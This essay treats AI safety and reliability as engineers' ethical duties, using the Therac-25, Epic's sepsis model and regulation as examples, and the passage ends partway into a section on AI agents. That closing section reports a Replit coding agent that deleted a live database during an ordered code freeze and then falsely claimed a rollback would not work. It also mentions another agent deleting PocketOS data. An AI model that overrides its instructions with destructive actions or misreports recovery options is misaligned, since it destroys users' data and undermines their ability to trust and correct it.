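# Safety and reliability of AI systems as ethical obligations of engineers

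## What safety, reliability and residual risk mean, and why engineers answer for them

Engineering ethics is the set of standards that engineers apply to their own professional conduct. Davis (2021) notes in *Engineering and ethics* that most engineering codes today declare the health, safety and welfare of the public "paramount". Much of the debate in the field concerns how to interpret "public", "safety" and "paramount".

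The rule is older than software, but it now also applies to people who build products with machine learning, in which developers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its instructions. Hospitals use such products to flag patients who may be getting worse, carmakers use them to steer and brake, and companies let them write and run code. Here, an engineer is anyone who designs, trains, tests or releases an AI product, with or without a professional licence. A bystander is someone who never chose to use the product but is put at risk by it, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car.

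The rule is hard to follow because no product is free of risk. An engineer has to estimate how much risk remains after testing, decide whether that amount is acceptable, and tell the people exposed to it.

### Harm, risk and safety

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. In software, a hazard can be thought of as a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances, such as an assistant holding the password to a customer database. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong when they are, and whether they can still avoid or limit the damage. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019),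 the risk-management standard known as ISO 14971, uses the same definitions and counts data as property that a device can damage, so a wiped database is a harm in the ordinary engineering sense.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use a simple measure of risk, the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Suppose one bookkeeping program makes a £10 error once in 100 uses and another makes a £1 million error once in 10 million uses. The expected loss is 10 pence per use in both cases. A test of 10,000 uses would turn up the first error about a hundred times and would almost certainly miss the second. Pan and colleagues regard the second pattern as common among AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), where most failures do no damage and a few are catastrophic.

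ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. They advise against using the word on labels and prefer, for example, "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

Reliability is different from safety. Pan and colleagues define an AI system's reliability as how dependably it performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated conditions. A driverless warehouse forklift could be reliable but unsafe. Its vision model might guide it to the right pallet 9,999 times in 10,000, month after month, as its designers intended. But if they never trained the model to recognise people, the forklift would not slow down for a worker standing in the aisle. Another team might build a forklift that moves slowly behind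 a pressure-sensitive bumper and stops whenever its camera picks up something the model cannot classify. That forklift would pose little danger to workers, but if it reached the pallet on only about half its trips, it would be too unreliable to be of much use.

Safety and reliability are easy to separate in a forklift because it can safely stop. An unreliable function is itself a hazard in products that cannot safely stop working, such as a car in the fast lane of a motorway or a heart monitor whose failure leaves the patient in danger.

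### What a claim of reliability needs

A figure such as "99 percent reliable" means nothing on its own. Pan and colleagues argue that it needs a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs and conditions the maker's claim covers) and documented evidence. Engineers can supply all three fairly easily for a pump but have trouble with each for a learned system.

A pump fails when its flow drops below a specified rate, but failure is much harder to define for a system that writes text or takes actions. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the model reached it from an invented premise. They also count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, even when the system completes the task correctly. If a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and refers the question to a person, they count that as a success. Two teams could apply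 different rules to the same logs and publish very different failure rates. A system can also fail without any single part failing. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

The envelope has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as the use the maker intended. ISO/IEC define foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour, including that of children and people with disabilities. A toaster's maker can list most of these uses, but a chatbot accepts any sentence, so its maker has no natural place to set the limit. The model will also usually answer as fluently outside the envelope as inside it. Inputs also drift, for example when a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or customers start to ask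 about a law passed after the developers trained the model.

Evidence comes from tests before release and from monitoring afterwards. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance of *n* independent uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*. After 300 runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. This bound assumes that future uses resemble the tested ones, which stops being true when the envelope drifts. It also requires a count of uses, which companies that publish incidents seldom disclose. ISO/IEC warn that a small number of past accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk.

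Evidence about a learned system also goes out of date. According to Pan and colleagues, test results hold only for the exact configuration tested, so after a change to the model, the prompt, the documents it searches or the tools it calls, engineers must retest whatever the change affects. Companies make such changes all the time, often to products that millions of people are using.

### Design first, then guards, then warnings

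Once engineers have identified a hazard, ISO/IEC require them to deal with it in a fixed order. They first remove or reduce it by design if they can. If that is not enough, they add guards and protective devices. Last, they provide information for users.

With an AI assistant that pays a firm's invoices, for example, the hazard is a payment to a fraudster. The engineers can design the assistant so that it cannot add a new payee. They can also add a guard, such as a separate program that holds every payment above a set amount until a person approves it. Finally, they can tell the firm's bookkeepers how often the assistant accepts forged invoices in tests. The measures come in this order because a hazard that designers have removed tends to stay removed, whereas guards break or people get round them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC therefore forbid makers to substitute a warning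 for design measures or guards that they could reasonably have provided.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures have been taken. Warnings are strictly one of those measures, since they can lower the risk slightly, but in practice they tell users about the risk that remains after design and guarding. A manufacturer therefore has to estimate that risk before it can write a truthful warning. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to evaluate the overall residual risk, judge it acceptable and then disclose the residual risks.

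What counts as design is somewhat unclear for AI products. Developers often train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This training seems closer to a guard built into the model than to a design measure, because the capability remains and the training only makes its use less likely. Pan and colleagues accept that such training helps, but they still want an independent mechanism, one that the agent cannot waive, to control what the agent may do.

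### How much risk is acceptable

ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. This definition gives engineers no numerical limit. In its medical standard, ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level either. The company that wants to sell the product therefore also decides how much risk is acceptable. Engineers and regulators use several tests to constrain that decision.

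British safety law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts. The test therefore favours safety from the start. What counts as reasonably practicable also changes with time, because a safeguard that was too expensive two years ago may now be cheap. ISO/IEC likewise call for a review of the tolerable level of risk when improvements become economically feasible. The weakness of the test is that it determines only when to stop spending, and the remaining risk may still be large.

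When a machine takes over a job from people, comparing their total error rates doesn't show who is harmed or how widely an error spreads. Suppose that nurses miss 5 in every 100 dangerous drug combinations and an AI tool misses 3. The tool misses fewer overall, but its misses may affect patients with rare diseases whose dangerous combinations the nurses would have caught. A faulty pattern in the tool also repeats in every hospital that installs it, while a tired nurse affects one ward. The result also depends on whether the tool is compared with an average nurse, a good nurse, or a good nurse with decent software.

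In medicine, the usual question is whether the benefit outweighs the risk. This works well for patients, who bear the risk but also get the treatment, and badly for bystanders, who get only the risk. ISO 14971 acknowledges that people judge a risk partly by whether exposure to it seems involuntary and whether it falls on a vulnerable group, so a total benefit greater than the total risk is not enough to make the risk acceptable.

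A product can pass one of these tests and fail another. The drug tool above passes the comparison with nurses, but if an inexpensive cross-check would catch one of its three misses, its makers have not brought the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The practicability test is usually the harder one for a product that already outperforms people, and it seems to me the closest to putting safety first.

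The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III) and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, providers must reduce the residual risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, until it "is judged to be acceptable". They must follow the familiar order of design, then controls, then information, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. Legislators did not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable, or by what test. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, an article about the draft law, argues that the Commission's original approach was unworkable and that legislators should bring in reasonableness and a weighing of costs and benefits. The final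 text moves slightly in that direction by covering only risks that providers can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A grace period also exempts any type and model already on the market by the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. Until these duties apply, the duty to judge residual risk for many AI products rests on professional ethics and whatever other law covers the product.

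An engineer who judges a risk acceptable can set out the reasons in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. A reader should be able to trace each claim to a test, a calculation or an operating record, and to see where the argument could fail. Pan and colleagues propose a similar document for AI, the "reliability case", which also lists the changes after which the maker must renew the evidence. Such cases have an obvious weakness, because the author usually wants the product released and can work backwards from the conclusion.

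### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. It contained no machine learning, but it is the standard example of how engineers can misjudge software risk. Eleven machines were installed in the United States and Canada, and six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They did not have AECL's detailed development records, so they had to infer much of what they report about its internal practice.

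The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger because a filter absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it would hit the patient directly. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off in that situation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had developed that software over several years, partly from the older machines' code.

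In March 1983 AECL analysed the new machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to smaller failures and combines their probabilities. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and they excluded any that remained. In their model, only broken hardware or random interference could make the computer fail. They assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either figure.

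The 3/*n* rule shows that AECL could not have had evidence for these numbers. Its quality assurance manager later told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if all those hours had been free of failures, they would support only a failure rate below about 1 in 900 hours. To support 10⁻¹¹ per hour, AECL would have needed some 34 million years of operation without a failure. The deeper mistake was to treat software like a part that wears out, when a programming error is present from the first day and causes a failure once a particular input triggers it.

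At a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, that input was an operator's quick correction. She entered "x" for X-ray, saw her mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and checked for edits only during the first part of that time, so it missed her correction. The machine stopped, displaying an underdose and the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. She was used to harmless stoppages and pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, the unit of radiation dose then in use, but the actual dose was later estimated from simulations at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The patient died five months later.

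The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students started practising on the machine, and he traced this to the unusual ways they edited the screen. The Therac-20's hardware kept the beam off and nobody was hurt. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, and that long-used code can become dangerous when engineers move it to a new machine.

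AECL's answers to hospitals did further damage. After the first overdose, in Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the second, in Ontario, the company suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch design anyway and announced that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later reported a suspicious burn, AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused it and said there had apparently been no similar cases. The Yakima physicist later wrote that the staff had ruled out an overdose because of the claimed improvement.

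After the March accident in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, asked AECL whether it knew of other overexposures. By his account, its staff said they knew of none, although the company had already dealt with the Ontario case. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, after the same sequence of keystrokes, the machine gave a second man a fatal overdose. Hager and the operator then worked at the console until they could reproduce the fault, which AECL's own engineers had failed to do.

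A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect in products already in use. For software it is usually an update, but the Therac-25 recall of 1987 also required hardware. Leveson and Turner's sidebar, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, describes a follow-up study in which AECL assumed a general software failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. They object that using one figure for every kind of software error is like using one figure for every kind of car breakdown. AECL also fitted interlocks that worked independently of the computer, which mattered far more than the estimate because they would protect a patient even if it was wrong. The reliance on software that contributed to the accidents has continued. Looking back after thirty years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls those too.

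### What the codes require

In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers told its members to treat protecting a client's or employer's interests as their first professional obligation. Its successor, IEEE, puts the public first. IEEE's *Engineering Ethics* lists members' commitments, which include holding the public's safety, health and welfare paramount and accepting only work within their competence. It describes the duty to report known hazards as one of the most demanding in practice.

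The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, opens its code with the same commitment to the public. In its position statement on AI, NSPE calls safety and reliability "paramount" and asks for rigorous verification, testing and continuous monitoring. It wants engineers to treat upgrades with the same standard of care as the first launch, which fits the point that evidence goes out of date when a model changes. People whose AI systems directly affect public safety should, in NSPE's view, meet the standards of professional licensure. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, asks its members in its 2018 code to take extraordinary care to identify and mitigate the risks of machine learning systems. Under the code, if a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, members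 should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it.

The newest text for British engineers is the Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2026), issued in February with the Royal Academy of Engineering. It names AI among the technologies whose risks engineers should consider fully, and it commits them to "acknowledge and communicate uncertainty, limits of evidence, and unknowns". AECL's engineers would have had trouble reconciling a probability of 10⁻¹¹ with that commitment. The statement calls the health and safety of others "a leading priority" for engineers, which is milder wording than the American codes use.

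The difference between "paramount" and "a leading priority" may be smaller than it looks. If safety meant freedom from all risk, a paramount duty of safety would forbid every product, since every product carries some risk. The word makes more sense when safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. Engineers may then weigh costs and benefits to decide what risk is acceptable, but they may not accept an unacceptable risk to increase revenue or meet a launch date. The codes do not specify the acceptable level of risk, so engineers have to argue for it case by case.

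### Why the duty falls on engineers

One reason engineers answer for safety is that they can know about dangers that users cannot detect. The staff at Yakima included a medical physicist, but they had no way to investigate the machine's software and had to rely on the manufacturer's word. Most users of AI products are in a worse position, since they can see the system's answers but not its test results or known faults. On almost any view of ethics, someone who knows of a danger that others cannot detect has a duty to tell them.

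The engineers who build a learned system often do not understand it either. No one can tell from a large model's parameters what it will do with a new input. This weakens the claim that engineers know the risk, but they still know what they tested, what they skipped and what surprised them. Their duty includes saying how little they know, which makes confident assurances harder to justify.

A second reason engineers answer for safety is that people rely on their work. Hospitals bought the Therac-25, and its operators pressed the proceed key, on the understanding that competent people had made it safe. One operator testified that her training had led her to believe the safety mechanisms made an overdose virtually impossible. A maker who invites this kind of trust, and profits from it, takes on an obligation to deserve it. It is hard to say exactly who owes what, because many people work on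 a large product and each engineer sees only part of it. Leveson and Turner warn that it is usually a serious mistake to attribute an accident to a single cause. Each engineer still bears part of the responsibility, but because it is shared, a company needs people with the authority to stop a release.

The last reason engineers answer for risk concerns consent. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued that engineering is a social experiment with the public as its subjects. Engineers release a product in partial ignorance of its effects, cannot be certain of the outcome, and learn from what happens, as researchers do in a laboratory. Medical researchers may not experiment on people without their informed consent, and Martin and Schinzinger thought the same principle should apply to engineers.

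The analogy is harder to apply to bystanders. A patient can ask about a machine before being treated with it, but a pedestrian has no say in which cars are on the road. Giving every bystander a veto would make engineering impractical. Martin and Schinzinger proposed that when engineers cannot identify everyone at risk, they should publish the relevant information widely and seek agreement from a group that represents people with similar interests and exposure. A regulator or an elected council can sometimes serve as this group, provided that the company has told it the truth. The analogy also implies duties after launch. A researcher has to monitor the subjects, report injuries and end the trial if it goes badly. An engineer who releases an AI product likewise has to monitor its effects, report harm and have a working way to withdraw it.

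## Epic's sepsis model: accuracy that did not carry over to new hospitals

Hospitals that bought the Therac-25 could not check its maker's claims about the software, but a hospital that buys a program to predict illness can compare the program's predictions with the records of thousands of its own patients. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published such a comparison for a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. They found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported.

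The model predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 percent increase in mortality. But doctors often cannot tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

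Epic released the model in 2018. It is a formula that gives a fixed weight to each input from the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and drugs, and combines them into a risk score. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold the hospital chooses. By 2021, 170 Epic customers were using the model in hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

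### What Epic told hospitals

Epic's documents put the model's discrimination, usually measured as the "area under the curve", at 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

Epic also gave hospitals figures for positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. In 2019 Aquino reported Epic's figures as 16 percent with the alert threshold at 4 percent, and 50 percent with the threshold at 40 percent. A hospital could therefore expect at least about one in six flagged patients to have sepsis.

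### What the Michigan researchers found

In a study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis with a definition close to the one federal agencies use, and did not credit the model with alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The model's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63.

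They also tested the alerts at the threshold the hospital had adopted, which was within the range Epic suggested. *External validation shows Epic Sepsis Model is a poor predictor of sepsis* (Dai and Pratte, 2021) gives the counts of patients flagged and missed, and the rest of the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| Hospitalisations | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
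| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It still flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18 percent of the total. Only 843 of those involved sepsis, giving a positive predictive value of 12 percent, which is lower than Epic's figure for even a very low threshold.

The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who did not have sepsis, was 95 percent, but sepsis is so uncommon that declaring every patient free of it would have been right 93 percent of the time. A patient's risk of sepsis was 6.6 percent before using the model and 5.4 percent if the model gave no alert, so a nurse could take very little reassurance from a missing alert.

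Over the 319 days of the study, the model flagged about 22 hospitalisations a day. Fewer than three of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed about five others a day who did. Nurses who examined each flagged patient once would have had to examine eight to find one case of sepsis. Often a doctor would already have been treating it, because only 7 percent of the sepsis patients (roughly 180 people, or one in every 39 flagged) were both flagged by the model and missed by clinicians.

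Frequent false alarms teach staff to ignore alerts, including the correct ones. False alarms can also distress conscientious staff. MedCity News (2021) described nurses who wondered, each time the warning appeared, whether they were failing the patient.

### Why the accuracy fell

The first cause was how Epic defined sepsis when developing the model. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Singh pointed out that billing practices differ between hospitals, and even between departments, so billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although hospitals wanted it to catch the cases that clinicians overlook.

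Some of the model's inputs reflect what a doctor already suspects, so a test can overstate how much warning the model gives. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 2 p.m. and orders antibiotics, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 5 p.m. A model with antibiotics among its inputs can raise its score at 2:15. A test based only on the formal criteria will count this as almost three hours of warning, even though the doctor learned nothing new from it. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a median lead time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments, so at least half of the alerts they timed gave no advance warning.

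The patients also differed from one hospital to the next. The clearest evidence comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the original model at four health systems using the same definition of sepsis and the same method. The model's discrimination still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies covering more than 900,000 patients and found a discrimination of 0.65. Almost all the variation between hospitals was beyond what chance would explain. Epic's own range came from three sites and may have been accurate for them.

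Even a model that ranks patients equally well everywhere will have a different positive predictive value where sepsis is rarer. At Michigan, about 6.6 percent of hospitalisations involved sepsis. If the model kept its sensitivity of 33 percent and its false-positive rate at a hospital where 2 percent of hospitalisations involved sepsis, the share of flagged patients with sepsis would fall from 12 percent to about 4 percent. Nurses there would have to examine about 26 flagged patients to find one case.

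The Michigan study used a different hospital, definition of sepsis and timing from Epic's analysis, so it cannot show how much each difference contributed to the drop from Epic's figures. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic could therefore report a correct number that misled buyers, because it measured something few of them would have asked about.

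### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. It considered their threshold low and suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and it recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed even more than 67 percent of cases. Its discrimination would still have been 0.63, because that measure does not depend on the threshold.

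Epic also denied that the model was secret. It said that customers' administrators could see the full formula, and that customers could read about the model's training and accuracy on a company website. This fairly answers the charge that Epic hid the model from the hospitals using it. But outside researchers had no such access, and the Michigan team objected that hospitals everywhere were relying on confidential documents that no independent reviewer had checked.

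In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that dealt with several of the criticisms. It replaces the fixed formula with a large set of decision trees, uses a clinical definition of sepsis as its target, and is trained on each hospital's records before it goes live. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it performed better than the original at every site and on every measure.

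Most of the alerts are still false. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the original. The threshold needed to reach that sensitivity was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. Staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that will develop within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate.

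Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 percent of the cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, a threshold meant to catch 60 percent of cases would catch about 42 percent there.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians. Across 198,494 visits, its discrimination was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train it, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other established definitions. The 0.89 figure fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctor suspected sepsis. Excluding predictions made after orders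 for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the figure.

The mix of patients also inflates the overall figure. About 68 percent of the visits were by patients the emergency department sent home, most of whom were easy to tell apart from sepsis patients. Among those admitted through the emergency department, discrimination was again 0.75. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another 2026 evaluation of the second version, found about six false alerts for every true one.

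Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts save lives, and they tested the model only at hospitals that had tuned it to their own patients. The evidence supports the claim that the second version predicts sepsis better, but does not yet show that using it improves patients' outcomes.

### The American rules in 2026

Two federal agencies share oversight of such software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but Congress has exempted some programs that support clinicians' decisions. TechTarget's *FDA Releases Guidance on AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Tools* reported that in 2022 the FDA listed software that predicts sepsis among the tools it should regulate as devices. The agency revised its guidance in January 2026, but the law firm Covington does not consider the revision a fundamental shift (*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision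 Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

Another law firm, Katten, advises in its *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* that software will probably escape regulation if it uses ordinary clinical information, offers options and explains its reasoning clearly enough for a clinician to evaluate. The firm says makers should expect oversight if their software issues urgent directives or obscures its logic. A sepsis alert uses ordinary information, but it concerns an emergency, and no nurse can follow a large set of decision trees at the bedside.

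The guidance is not binding, and hospitals adopted these tools before the question was settled. In May 2026 Bayesian Health, a competitor of Epic, announced that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor. According to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, it was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared. If so, Epic's model had no such clearance, although hundreds of hospitals had been using it for years.

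The other agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies health record software. Since January 2025 it has required certified products to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including how the developer validated it. The list in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also includes the tool's intended use, its out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. If this rule had existed in 2018, a careful buyer might have noticed the billing codes.

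ONC is withdrawing the requirement through a new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), which came out in October. From 28 December developers no longer have to supply the 31 facts or apply risk management to these tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic replies that the information was mainly useful to the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, as some public commenters had also argued. This seems the stronger argument, since a committee deciding whether to install the model has more time to read about training data than a nurse with a deteriorating patient.

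### What the maker owes and what the hospital owes

Only the maker can state the conditions under which the model works reliably, because only the maker knows how it built and tested the model. For Epic's first version, an honest statement would have said that the accuracy figures came from three sites, that "sepsis" meant whatever those sites had billed as sepsis, and that onset was timed from when a clinician acted. Epic's later warning about the first hour shows how useful such a statement can be. Hospitals could learn from it that the model could not help some of their patients, and Wong and colleagues could then count those patients.

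The maker also has a duty to publish enough for buyers to check the model. Hospitals have statisticians and lawyers that ordinary consumers lack, but this expertise is of little use without the facts. Publication also lets hospitals learn from each other's tests. An editorial published alongside the Michigan study argued that more complex models would be harder for hospitals to validate, and that developers would then have to publish more or provide code and data on request. Epic's move from a formula to decision trees makes that argument more pressing.

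Local testing is mainly the hospital's job, since the hospital has the patients and decides who will respond to alerts. Mass General Brigham did this well by running the model silently before deciding whether to use it. The maker should provide a silent mode and a way to compare scores with outcomes.

Small hospitals have fewer sepsis cases with which to test the model. The two smallest hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. A hospital needs about 92 cases to measure a sensitivity of around 60 percent to within 10 percentage points, and each of these two would need roughly ten months to collect that many. A maker that sells to such hospitals should pool results from similar ones or tell them it does not know how well the model will work there.

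Both the hospital and the maker are responsible for monitoring the model after the sale. The hospital can check which alerts were right, but this is difficult once the model is in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the clinical definition of sepsis, so the model can appear more accurate simply because doctors act on its alerts. The maker can compare results across all its customers and correct the product.

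Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that in October 2026 groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. For Epic's model, which is simpler software, that argument is only partly right, because Epic could not have known how the model would perform at Michigan without Michigan's records. But once the results were in, only Epic could act on them for every customer. In August 2025, almost three years after the second version came out, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first. Epic owes those customers a plain account of how much worse the first version performs, and help replacing it.

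## AI agents on live systems: the Replit deletion and how reliability is measured

Epic's sepsis model could only alert a nurse or doctor, who then decided what to do. An AI agent acts on its own conclusions. If it concludes that a database needs clearing and has the access to clear it, it may delete the data before anyone has read its reasoning. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the American company Replit deleted a live business database in this way.

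### The Replit deletion

Replit runs a platform where people describe the software they want and an agent writes, runs and publishes it. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, tried it by building an application and posted about his progress. He still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

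Lemkin had ordered a "code and action freeze", which meant the agent was to change nothing. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. On the ninth day he discovered that the agent had deleted the production database, which held his live data. Fortune (2025) reported the loss of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

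The agent had run destructive commands after some database queries returned no results. When Lemkin asked why, it said it had panicked. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model produces a plausible explanation for its actions whether or not the explanation is accurate.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the project, would not work. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, a rollback also reverses database changes. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore. The false statement could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, since a user who believed it might have abandoned data that still existed.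 Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

In SaaStr's account, the biggest problem was that the agent could reach live data while it was developing the application. Lemkin had assumed that the test version had its own database, but it shared one with the live version. In a post on 20 July, which NDTV reproduced, Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He offered a refund, promised a postmortem and said that Replit had started to separate development and live databases automatically. Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

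Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the separation as a beta feature that gave developers a separate development database by default. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but can only read a copy of the production one. Unlike Lemkin's freeze, this restriction does not depend on the agent obeying it.

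### The same gap at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the company's production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

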